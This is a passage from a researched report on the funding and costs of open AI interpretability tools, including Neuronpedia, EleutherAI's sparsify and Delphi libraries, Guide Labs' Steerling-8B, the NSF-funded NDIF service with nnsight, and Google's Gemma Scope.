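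Lin compared interp-engine with Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large Chinese open-weight model, interp-engine finished a Jacobian lens task about seven times as fast and produced the same output. The 40-fold gain mentioned earlier is in throughput, the amount of text processed in a given time. That gain is probably larger because vLLM handles many requests together, which helps a busy website more than a single user.

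If a GPU server costs $10 an hour, a job that takes 40 hours with the slower library would cost $400, and the same job at 40 times the throughput would cost $10. A website seldom saves that much, because its server has to keep the model loaded in case someone visits, and an hour without visitors still costs $10. Lin also gives no figures for the setup that the engine replaced on Neuronpedia, which may have been faster or slower than plain Transformers.

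Decode's bill may not fall at all, because he plans to use the extra capacity to offer more on the site. A separate tool that comes with the engine could cut spending more directly. It finds the smallest GPU setup that will hold a given model, so people who run their own copies can avoid renting more than they need.

Decode's own site depends on interp-engine, so Decode expects to keep supporting new models in it. That gives Decode a stronger reason to maintain interp-engine than TransformerLens's original author had to maintain his library once he no longer worked on it. But the maintenance will last only as long as Decode can pay Lin and his colleagues.

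### How much the first $27,500 explains

In its 2026 appeal for donations, Manifund presents the regrants to Lin and Bloom as one of its early successes. It says the regrants totaled $27,500 and the recipients went on to produce tools that researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind use. Manifund doesn't say the money caused all of this, but a prospective donor could easily infer that it did.

Lin built the first version of Neuronpedia before the $2,500 grant. He combined data from Neuroscope, an earlier website by Nanda, with data and code that OpenAI's Superalignment team had released for explaining GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4. William Saunders gave informal advice. The grant may have encouraged Lin to continue, and perhaps made other funders take notice, but Effective Ventures gave ten times as much, $25,000, soon afterwards.

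Lin's labour was probably worth more than either. At Chen's estimated rate, the roughly 30 weeks from July 2023 to early February 2024 would have cost between $75,000 and $200,000 on the open market. Lin received $27,500 (coincidentally the same total as Manifund's two regrants). If he worked full-time throughout, he in effect donated roughly $50,000 to $170,000, besides what he spent on servers.

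Manifund has a better case for having made a difference with Bloom. He switched to SAEs and wrote his training library while living on its donors' money, and the two main donors readily agreed to the change. His Lightspeed grant might have replaced that money, but he received nothing in the programme's first round of payments, so without Manifund he could have gone several months with no income. Google DeepMind had already turned him down for a job. He might have found other work, or come to SAEs somewhat later.

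Other people would probably have written similar software eventually. Bloom says he built his library on existing open-source ones, and LTFF was already paying $40,000 every six months to Logan Smith, whose team had published early results with SAEs. Anthropic published similar results around the same time. The $25,000 may well have produced a good, documented library some months sooner, which was very useful because many people were about to start training SAEs.

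Manifund also chose this example after seeing how its grants turned out. It has spent $5.2 million on regranting, and with so many grants, a few would probably succeed even if most achieved little. To judge whether the next $27,500 will do as well, a donor also needs the results of the ordinary grants. It helps that Manifund lets people inspect all of its regrants, but its appeal focuses on the best ones.

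If any grant kept Neuronpedia running, it was probably one of those that followed Lin's February 2024 applications. He had no outside money left, his public appeal was failing, and the site was about to need GPUs that he could not easily afford. Even then, if either LTFF or OpenAI had refused him, the other's grant might have been enough. If both had refused, Lin might have kept a small site going in his spare time, but he would have struggled to host tens of millions of latents a year later.

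## EleutherAI and Guide Labs: larger philanthropic grants for open tools

The developers of TransformerLens and Neuronpedia mostly lived on grants that lasted months. In 2023 Open Philanthropy made two larger, longer grants, giving $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI and $750,000 over 18 months to Guide Labs, a start-up. That is about $660,000 a year for EleutherAI and $500,000 a year for Guide Labs. EleutherAI's team went on to write free software that other researchers use. The results of the Guide Labs grant are harder to judge, because the company soon raised far more from investors and built its own language model.

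### A volunteer group that needed salaries

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord group chat for people who wanted to build a public equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. It became a nonprofit in early 2023. By then, most contributors could not keep up advanced research on top of a forty-hour job, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. Its first backers were mostly companies, including Stability AI, Hugging Face, Canva, and the GPU rental firms CoreWeave and Lambda.

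Open Philanthropy's grant followed in November 2023, for Nora Belrose's research programme. Open Philanthropy wrote that she would conduct interpretability research and hire others to assist her, but did not mention software. People on the server were already discussing SAEs, and Logan Smith's team had done part of its early work there that summer.

The grant covers more than a fifth of EleutherAI's budget, which was under $3 million a year in early 2025. The budget figure comes from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), which also lists the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, among EleutherAI's funders. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have hired away EleutherAI staff at three or four times their pay, so those who stay give up a lot of income, as Bryce Meyer probably did at TransformerLens.

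The US government has also provided computing for EleutherAI's large models, but it is not known to have supported the interpretability tools. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told a US Senate forum in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* that her group and two foreign partners held the only major grant for advancing AI on the government's largest supercomputer. She called this an exception and asked for much more public money.

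### Training an SAE without storing activations

EleutherAI opened the code repository for sparsify, its library for training SAEs and transcoders, in May 2024, six months after the grant.

EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* explains that sparsify, unlike SAELens and most other libraries of its type, computes activations while it trains the SAE. It runs the model on a small batch of text, uses the activations for one training step, and then discards them. The other libraries first run the model over all the training text and save the activations to disk, then train the SAE from the saved copy.

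Sparsify saves a lot of disk space because the space it needs doesn't grow with the amount of text the researcher uses. One layer of Gemma 2 2B produces 2,304 numbers per token, so storing them for a billion tokens at two bytes each would take about 4.6 terabytes, more than all the data Neuronpedia held when it went open source.

The drawback appears when the researcher wants to train a second SAE with different settings, because the model has to process all the text again. Running a network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. Gemma 2 2B has roughly 2 billion parameters (leaving out its vocabulary table) and the SAE from the earlier example has 75 million, so the costs per token are approximately

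$$\text{model: } 2 \times 2\text{ billion} = 4\text{ billion}, \qquad \text{SAE: } 6 \times 75\text{ million} = 0.45\text{ billion}$$

Training a single SAE takes the same computation whether or not the activations are saved. For ten SAEs with different settings, a researcher who saves the activations runs the model once and trains ten times, which takes 8.5 billion operations per token. Without saved activations, the researcher has to run the model again for each SAE, which brings the total to 44.5 billion, about five times as much.

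Two features of sparsify partly offset this. One run of the model produces activations at every layer, so a researcher can use the same run to train SAEs for many layers, and sparsify can put each layer's SAE on a different GPU. Sparsify also limits the number of active latents directly instead of using the older penalty, λ, so the researcher doesn't have to retrain to find a value of λ that leaves the right number active.

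EleutherAI describes sparsify as a lean library with few options and does not plan to support the older penalty. It suits a team that has settled on a method and wants to apply it to big models. Someone who wants to compare many settings on a small model is probably better off with SAELens, so the two libraries overlap less than their descriptions suggest.

### Delphi and the cost of checking a label

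A large SAE can have more than 100,000 latents per layer, all of which need labels. Delphi, the team's second library, gets a language model to write the labels and then to test them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the process:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each latent is active.
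2. Show another model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 short passages that activate the latent, with the important words marked, and ask for an explanation.
3. Give the explanation to a model that has not seen those passages, and test whether it can tell which new passages activate the latent.

Generating explanations costs about $200 per million latents. Checking them costs far more, so the team looked for cheaper checks than simulation, the OpenAI method that the early Neuronpedia used. In "detection", the model only has to predict whether a passage activates the latent. In "fuzzing", it is given a passage with some words marked and predicts whether those words activate the latent. "Embedding" uses a much smaller model to measure how similar the passage is to the explanation.

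| Check | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing therefore costs at most a fifth as much as simulation, and its scores match human judgments slightly better, although the human comparison covered only 81 latents. For the 295,000 latents in Joseph Bloom's first set on Neuronpedia, fuzzing would cost about $2,000. A researcher without a local model would have to use the most expensive form of simulation, which would cost $55,000, more than Bloom's whole grant from Manifund's donors.

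People outside EleutherAI use Delphi's method. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 to explain and score 540 latents, $45 of it on scoring. That is much more per latent than EleutherAI's own figures, perhaps because of a more expensive model, but a student could still afford it. *Automating interpretability with agents* calls Delphi the current standard for labelling latents. The researchers built an AI agent that could run its own experiments on a latent. It scored 82%, compared with 84% for Delphi and 58% for human experts using Neuronpedia. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the latents themselves, more than the explanations, now limit the scores. If so, funding a more sophisticated version of Delphi would achieve little.

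### What else the four years paid for

The grant is clearly linked to Delphi, since Paulo and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for funding the work and CoreWeave for the computing. Paulo and Belrose (2025) name the same two supporters in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. CoreWeave's in-kind support left more of the grant for salaries. The sparsify documentation names no funder, but the same team wrote sparsify and used it in work that the grant supported.

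Much of the team's time went into research. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists work by Belrose on how networks learn and on whether interpretability methods also work on a different kind of model. Nobody has published how the grant was divided between research and software. If a quarter went into software, that would be about $660,000, more than four times the known grants for TransformerLens.

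The research also changed the tools. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared the two methods on the same model and data and found the transcoders' latents significantly easier to interpret. Another of the team's papers found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents, which is evidence against the idea that an SAE will reveal the model's one true list of concepts. A group contracted to deliver an SAE library might have been slower to look for such problems, but Belrose's team could publish them and use sparsify to train transcoders instead.

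By 2026 the team had moved further from SAEs. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to something a model does. The library includes the first open-source versions of three leading methods. In one test, the team removed the 10% of training tokens that Bergson rated most important for a model's biosecurity knowledge, then retrained the model. The model's error on the biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed tokens at random.

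Bergson gives users a choice that sparsify makes for them. It can save a record for every training example and reuse it for many questions, or process the examples afresh and keep only the scores. Quirke and colleagues name no funder. Open Philanthropy probably paid for some of the work, since Belrose and two of her current colleagues are among the authors and its four-year grant from November 2023 would still have been running. Three of the nine authors are independent and may well have worked unpaid.

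It is less clear who now maintains the older libraries. EleutherAI's *Staff* lists three people on the interpretability team, Belrose, David Johnston and Gonçalo Paulo, who are the most likely maintainers. EleutherAI was still changing Delphi's code in December 2025, two years into the grant. But Alex Mallen, who helped write Delphi, and Lucia Quirke, Bergson's first author, are not on the staff list. They may have left or may contribute in some other way. Either way, the three listed researchers have at least three libraries to maintain while also writing papers. If they stop, anyone can copy and repair the code, because sparsify and Bergson use the MIT licence and Delphi uses the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

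### Guide Labs and the tools it promised

The August 2023 grant to Guide Labs was explicitly for tools, unlike the EleutherAI grant. Open Philanthropy said the project would develop and test ways to diagnose AI errors and guide models, and that the tools would be freely available to the public.

In November 2024, with about three months of the grant's term left, Guide Labs announced $9.3 million from investors led by Initialized Capital, more than 12 times the grant. The announcement does not mention Open Philanthropy. In it, the company argued that explanations of an ordinary model's answers often have little to do with how it reached them, so developers should build in interpretability from the start. A doctor could then see why a medical model made a diagnosis, or a loan officer could check whether a model had relied on an applicant's race. The company said it had already built such a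 model, with about a billion parameters, and would let selected organisations test it.

Guide Labs released a public model 15 months later. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that can trace any token it writes to the relevant part of the prompt, to concepts a person can understand, and to its training data. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept while the model writes. This is similar to steering with an SAE, except that the concepts are built into the model, so nobody has to find them afterwards. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports that it performs comparably to models trained on two to seven times as much data. In June, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reported that capability and interpretability improved as models of this kind got larger.

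Guide Labs released the code for Steerling-8B under the Apache 2.0 licence and provides the trained parameters for research and evaluation. The model fits on one high-end gaming GPU. The first downloadable version could not yet trace output to training data, one of the three abilities described in the announcement, and did not include code for further training.

Steerling-8B does roughly what the grant described, because it helps people find the source of an error and guide the model, but it does this only for itself. Researchers can't use its concepts to explain why Gemma or Qwen made a mistake, whereas sparsify and Delphi work on many models. Steerling-8B also appeared a year after the 18-month grant should have ended, so investors probably paid for most of it. It is unclear which of the company's tools the $750,000 paid for. Guide Labs published several other projects in December 2025,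 including two about training data, Atlas and PRISM, but those also came after the grant's term.

### A researcher's agenda and a company's plans

The EleutherAI grant led to at least two widely usable libraries, although Open Philanthropy's description of it did not mention software. It is hard to connect the Guide Labs grant to any particular tool, even though Open Philanthropy said it would produce free ones. One reason for the difference is that Belrose's team at EleutherAI needed the software for its own experiments, since people could not explain millions of latents by hand. Guide Labs also needed internal tools, but a company has to consider whether a tool would help a competitor or could become a product.

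Being a company makes it easier to raise money. At six operations per parameter per training token, the final training run for Steerling-8B would have taken about 45,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre GPU, if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. That is around $135,000 at $3 an hour. The $750,000 grant could have covered this, but probably not the earlier years of salaries and failed experiments. If the grant helped Guide Labs survive until investors arrived, it may have contributed to a much larger project than it could have paid for alone, but if the investors would have come anyway, it mostly saved them money.

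Investors will eventually want a return, and the company's stated aim has always been to bring interpretable models to market. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) presents these models as a new way of building AI, whereas most interpretability tools help researchers reverse engineer finished models. Julius Adebayo, the chief executive, could reasonably decide to make the next model a paid product. Users would keep the code they already had but would have no right to the next version. A funder who mainly wanted a public tool could reduce this risk by making payments conditional on a release under a named licence, though it is not known whether Open Philanthropy did so.

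A prominent venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she declined because she wanted there to be experts with no financial stake in the technology's commercial success. When she asks major foundations for money, they still ask how they can be sure that EleutherAI won't become a business, as OpenAI did after starting as a nonprofit.

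## nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric: a government grant for shared computing

Unlike the tools described so far, NDIF is funded mainly by the US government. Researchers use this shared computing service through the nnsight library. In May 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $9 million for Northeastern University in Boston to build it. Open Philanthropy had been funding the lab of the project's director, the computer scientist David Bau, since 2022.

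### Models that don't fit in a university lab

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A typical high-end GPU in a university cluster holds 80 gigabytes, so a group would need at least 11 of them just to load the model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that well-equipped labs can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Larger models are much harder to study, because researchers have to split them across several machines and make their experiments work with the code that splits them. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, puts the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters.

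Companies run models of this size for millions of customers, but their systems return only the output. Bau told Northeastern Global News, in *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*, that companies hide the steps in between for efficiency. Renting access to an open-weight model from a commercial host usually doesn't reveal those steps either, because the standard serving programs were built to return text quickly.

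To see how this affects research, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started with the 411 works cited in a survey of interpretability. They kept the 184 papers that studied the internals of open-weight transformers and recorded the largest model in each. They looked up each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40%. The median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

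It is harder to tell how much of the gap free computing could close. A researcher testing a new method may prefer GPT-2 because each run takes seconds and there are many earlier results to compare with. Training SAEs for a 405-billion-parameter model would also be very expensive, even if someone else hosted the model for free. The sample comes from one survey's reference list, and the team had to estimate some older models' scores from those of similarly sized models.

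Still, many researchers kept using weak models after much better ones became available, so a shortage of good open models can't be the whole explanation. The cost and difficulty of running the better ones are probably part of the reason too.

### From a block of Python to a shared server

With nnsight, a researcher writes an experiment as a short block of Python. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the prompt is "The truth is the", and the researcher sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10. The model then reverses its meaning and produces a word like "lie" instead of "truth". Adapted to the current version of the library, which PyPI's *nnsight* documents, the code looks like this:

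```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
mlp = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10   # change three neurons
    logits = model.output.logits.save()        # ask for the scores back

print(model.tokenizer.decode(logits[0, -1].argmax(-1)))
```

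Setting `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF, which requires a free key. Without that setting, the same code runs on the researcher's own computer, so people can develop a method on a small model there and then try it on a large one through NDIF.

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, a remote experiment goes through five steps:

1. The researcher's computer downloads an outline of the model without its parameters, which is small enough for a laptop.
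2. nnsight records the operations in the block instead of carrying them out. The recording is called an intervention graph.
3. nnsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file, and NDIF passes it to the GPUs that already hold the model.
4. The model processes the prompt. When it reaches layer 16, the server changes the three neurons, and the model continues from the changed values.
5. The server sends back whatever the researcher marked with `.save()` and discards everything else.

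The graph specifies exactly where the experiment connects to the model. Let *V* be the values that the model computes and *A* the operations that it performs on them. The experiment has its own values *V′* and operations *A′*. Two sets of arrows join them:

$$\text{getters: } \mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \text{setters: } \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

A getter carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter carries one back. In the example, one getter takes the neurons of layer 16 to the operation that changes three of them, and a setter returns the result to the model. Another getter collects the final scores. The combined graph cannot contain a loop, so an edit at layer 16 can use an activation from layer 5 but not one from layer 20, which depends on the edit.

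This design lets many people use one copy of a model. Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, let users attach any code to a running model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, that made it unsafe for two people to share a copy, so each user had to start their own. NDIF's server applies the operations in a request only while that request runs, so the next user gets the original model.

As with Garcon, sending back only the results avoids huge downloads. For each token, Llama 3.1 405B produces a vector of 16,384 numbers at each of its 126 layers, or about 4 megabytes in total. For 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, that is over 400 gigabytes, which would take nearly two hours to download at 60 megabytes a second. If the researcher only wants to know how much an edit changed each answer, the server can calculate that and return a single number per prompt.

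nnsight's developers have since changed how the library works. Its guide, NNsight, explains that the library now extracts the code from the block and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value that the model has not yet computed. Researchers write nearly the same block as before, but they now work with the real values instead of placeholders. If NDIF runs this code on its own servers, it needs another way to keep users from interfering with one another, since arbitrary code was the problem with Garcon.

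nnsight works with any network written in PyTorch, the most common library for building neural networks, and that includes image generators. TransformerLens covers far fewer kinds of network but gives the same names to equivalent parts of every model. In nnsight, the layers of GPT-2 and Llama have different names, so an experiment written for one needs editing before it runs on the other. The team has a separate package, NNterp, to standardise methods across models, according to *NDIF*, a 2026 conference poster from Northeastern.

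### How much time sharing saves

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a machine that had four H100 GPUs and had to load each model itself. On each, they ran activation patching on a batch of 32 examples, replacing activations from one prompt with those from another. The table gives times in seconds. OPT is an older family of models from Meta.

| Model | Own machine: load | Own machine: run | NDIF: set up | NDIF: run |
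|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

NDIF has almost no loading time because the model is already in memory, but each run takes longer because the request has to travel over a network. With Llama 3.1 70B, a researcher using NDIF saves about 43 seconds at the start and loses about 0.4 seconds on every run. Someone who keeps the model loaded on their own machine therefore spends less time in total after about 114 runs with Llama 3.1 70B, or 27 with OPT 66B.

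So NDIF saves little time for people who already have four H100s. It is much more useful to people who have none, but the test could not measure that benefit because it compared NDIF with a machine that could run every model.

On a researcher's own hardware, nnsight is about as fast as other libraries. It patched Llama 3.1 8B in 0.34 seconds, and TransformerLens took 0.33. TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 6 for nnsight, probably because it converted the parameters. TransformerLens version 3 no longer does this, so the difference may well have shrunk.

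The team also tested Petals, an alternative that runs on volunteers' GPUs instead of government computers, with each GPU holding a few layers of a large model. Petals was about as fast as NDIF at ordinary processing but much slower at patching, because it has to send activations to the researcher's machine for editing and then back, while NDIF edits them on the server.

Sharing a model saves memory, but it doesn't give the GPUs more computing power. In a test with up to 100 simulated users, NDIF handled requests one after another, and the typical wait rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. Each of these small requests had at most 24 words of input and returned the output of one layer. Real requests can take much longer to run, because nnsight lets a researcher send a whole training loop as one request. If NDIF ran such a job in the same queue, everyone behind it would have to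 wait. The team planned to process several users' requests together, which would reduce waits for short tasks.

### What the $9 million covers

The award averages $2.25 million a year, more than three times Open Philanthropy's grant to EleutherAI. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* lists it as a cooperative agreement, meaning the agency stays closely involved in the work. The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028.

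NSF committed only part of the $9 million at the start. Agencies often fund long awards in instalments, partly because Congress sets their budgets year by year. NSF first obligated (legally committed) $1,609,400. By 12 August 2025, less than a third of the way through the award's term, it had raised the total to $6,191,643, just over two-thirds of the full amount.

That left about $2.8 million, the part that a cut to NSF's budget would be most likely to affect. If the project spent an even $2.25 million a year, the money committed by August 2025 would last until about January 2027, or somewhat longer if hiring was slow at first. NSF may have added another instalment since then, but no later figure or cut to the award seems to be public.

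Most of the money probably pays for people. NDIF lists Bau and four other professors, three software engineers and a technical outreach manager. NSF also expected the project to support graduate students and run a national training programme. NDIF works with a network of 63 universities and colleges on the training.

The engineers make nnsight's upkeep much less precarious than that of TransformerLens, which has depended on one main maintainer at a time. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) lists ten updates in the three and a half months to mid-January 2026. One included 59 sets of changes, several from an outside contributor, and thousands of lines of new documentation. The NSF grant covers such work. The team was still releasing new versions in late November 2026.

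The award does not seem to cover the main computers. HigherGov records no planned payments to other institutions, and the GPUs belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. NSF also supports that centre's machines, so the public is paying more for NDIF than the $9 million award. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. At $3 an hour per GPU, renting the eight H200s alone would cost about $210,000 a year.

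NDIF was originally meant to use DeltaAI, a new NCSA cluster that had not yet opened when NCSA published *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues later thanked DeltaAI's staff for providing the project's main computing. NDIF now says its machines are part of Delta, another NCSA cluster, so it may have moved or may use both.

NDIF also receives support from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a second federal programme, which gives American researchers and students access to computing, data and software from government agencies and companies. NSF leads it with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the programme has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024, and NDIF uses some of its resources. NSF does not say how much NDIF receives or whether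 this is separate from its time on the Illinois machines.

NAIRR is changing from a pilot into a permanent programme, and NSF has invited bids to run its operations centre. A permanent NAIRR could be a suitable host for NDIF after 2028, although NSF has announced no such plan.

### Open Philanthropy paid the lab first

Open Philanthropy began supporting Bau's research two years before the NSF award. He was one of 24 named recipients in Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), a funding round worth $14.5 million in total. His share is not public, but the later grants are:

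| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Bau's research | Not published |
| November 2022 | Bau's research on interpreting language models, two years | $562,128 |
| September 2023 | A postdoctoral position for Sam Marks in Bau's lab | $116,072 |
| May 2024 | Bau's research on interpreting language models, two years | $1,095,017 |

The three known amounts total about $1.77 million. Open Philanthropy's description of the November 2022 grant doesn't mention nnsight or a computing service. Neither do its pages *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023), about Marks's position, and *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024), about the largest grant.

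But the software was under way during the earlier two-year grant of November 2022. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the team created the repository for NDIF's server in July 2023 and the one for nnsight that October, about six months before the NSF award began.

Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues credit Open Philanthropy with supporting six of their paper's 20 authors, including Bau and Marks. A seventh, Can Rager, had a Manifund regrant. The six do not include the joint first authors, Fiotto-Kaufman and Alexander Loftus. Fiotto-Kaufman is NDIF's principal software engineer, and it is unclear who paid him before NSF did. Even if none of Open Philanthropy's money went to him, it may have helped indirectly, since a professor whose students have outside funding can spend more of the lab's other money on an engineer.

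The grants may also have made it easier to win the NSF award. By 2024 Bau could show early versions of the software and an active research group that needed such a service. Many applicants for government money have no prototype to show. Still, Bau was an established researcher with four other professors on his team, so he might have won the award without Open Philanthropy's help.

Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to the lab in the same month as NSF's announcement, so government funding did not lead it to withdraw. NSF was paying for a service open to researchers across the country, while Open Philanthropy was paying for the research of this one lab, which could also use the service.

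### Who uses NDIF, and what it can hold

To use NDIF's computers, researchers create an account through CILogin, which lets them sign in with their university credentials. For restricted models, they also need the developer's permission. People who don't want to write code can use Workbench, a website for running experiments on the same models. The team presents it as a tool for teaching and quick exploration.

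By mid-2026, NDIF's home page listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm". Hot models are presumably loaded on GPUs, while warm ones take some time to load when someone requests them.

NDIF would need such a system because its hardware can hold either Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek R1, but not both at once. Its eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and DeepSeek R1 takes up about 670 at one byte.

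Researchers can also ask NDIF to load other models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* gives examples such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. It also mentions checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training that researchers can use to study how an ability develops. Loading models on request makes the service more useful to people with unusual questions, but each model loaded for one person takes up memory that others might want.

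NDIF shows whether a request is queued, running or complete, and how long each stage has taken. It does not seem to publish average waiting times or a record of outages, so it is hard to judge whether someone with a conference deadline could rely on it.

Usage figures are also hard to interpret. By mid-2026, NDIF counted more than 110 published papers that had used NDIF or nnsight, on subjects such as how models represent concepts in several languages and how they reason about other people's beliefs. Its online chat group had over 1,200 members, and nnsight had more than 850 stars on GitHub, up from 388 in October 2024.

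NSF had committed $6.2 million, or about $56,000 for each of the 110 papers. That would be reasonable if most of the papers had needed a model their authors could not otherwise run. But the count includes papers that used only nnsight, which works on a researcher's own hardware and would cost far less to maintain than the whole project. The number of experiments on models above 70 billion parameters would be a better measure, but NDIF does not appear to publish it.

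Researchers also have more alternatives to NDIF than they did in 2024. At $3 an hour per GPU, renting eight H200s for 40 hours would cost $960, which many grants could cover. Getting an experiment to work on a model split across eight GPUs used to be harder than paying for them, but nnsight has supported this since December 2025 through vLLM, which Neuronpedia's engine also uses. Coding agents can help with the setup too, and the nnsight team publishes instructions for them. NDIF remains better for a student with no budget, or for anyone who needs a large model for only a few minutes at a time.

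Bau hoped that NDIF would eventually lead to similar access to commercial models, and his 2024 memo described the NSF service as a pilot for a standard that companies could adopt. A company could let outsiders examine a closed model through nnsight without giving them its parameters. Most experiments need only small downloads, so the host could set a low limit on the data leaving its servers. Even if all the users worked together, copying the parameters would then take months or years. However, the company would have to pay for the computing and would let outsiders look for faults in its product. The models that NDIF names on its site all have public parameters.

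Even among those models, the largest are becoming too big for NDIF's hardware. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, nearly twice the memory of NDIF's biggest machine. At one byte per parameter it would just fit, with little room left for the activations that researchers want to study.

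## Gemma Scope: what a company can release that small grants cannot buy

NDIF lends researchers a large model for short experiments. Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes far more computing than that, and the biggest free sets have come from companies. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, in July 2024, and a larger suite for Gemma 3 in December 2025. It does not seem to have made one for Gemma 4. Reproducing Gemma Scope would probably have cost an outsider several hundred thousand dollars in computing alone, which is more than most grants in this field but less than the largest. Google left much of the hosting, labelling and teaching to others.

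### SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2

A researcher following a computation from prompt to answer needs SAEs throughout the model. In early 2024, most work on modern models covered a single layer, and some of the best-known SAEs were for companies' private models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) set out to cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model.

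The Gemma Scope team trained SAEs at three places in each layer: the attention head outputs, the output of the MLP (the part that processes each token separately) and the residual stream. The two smaller models have 68 layers between them, or 204 places, and two dictionary sizes at each place make 408 SAEs. The team released several versions of each one, with different numbers of active latents, because researchers do not agree on how to tell which SAE is best. That brought the total to more than 2,000.

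These SAEs use a design called JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold. If a latent's value is below the threshold, the SAE sets it to zero, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The loss that training reduces is

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active latents})$$

The older penalty in Joseph Bloom's SAEs grew with the size of each activation, so training pushed every latent to be weaker than it should be. JumpReLU's penalty is the same for each active latent, however strongly that latent activates.

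The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. One with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPU chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. Supplying the data was also difficult, because a single training job on Gemma 2 9B had to read more than a gigabyte of saved activations every second. The team built servers that read the data once and passed it to several jobs at the same time. It saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations in total.

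### What an outsider would have paid

Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3. That allows a rough estimate of the bill for someone renting GPUs:

1. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.15 × 10²³ operations.
2. 20% of this is 6.3 × 10²² operations.
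3. An Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40% of its top speed. One GPU would need about 500 million seconds, or 140,000 hours.
4. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the bill is $280,000.

The same work would cost about $130,000 on newer H100s, at the speed and $3 price assumed above for Steerling-8B. But Google trained in 32-bit precision, which can halve an A100's speed, so an exact copy on those older chips might cost twice the earlier estimate.

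Judging by their sizes and token counts, training the released SAEs, with about five versions of each, would take roughly the same number of operations. So the 20% seems to leave little room for failed experiments, and an outsider would have needed extra computing for those, as well as staff. Ten people wrote the paper, and if each spent three months on the project, at an assumed $300,000 a year, their time would have cost $750,000. None of these figures is Google's actual cost, since it owns its chips instead of renting them.

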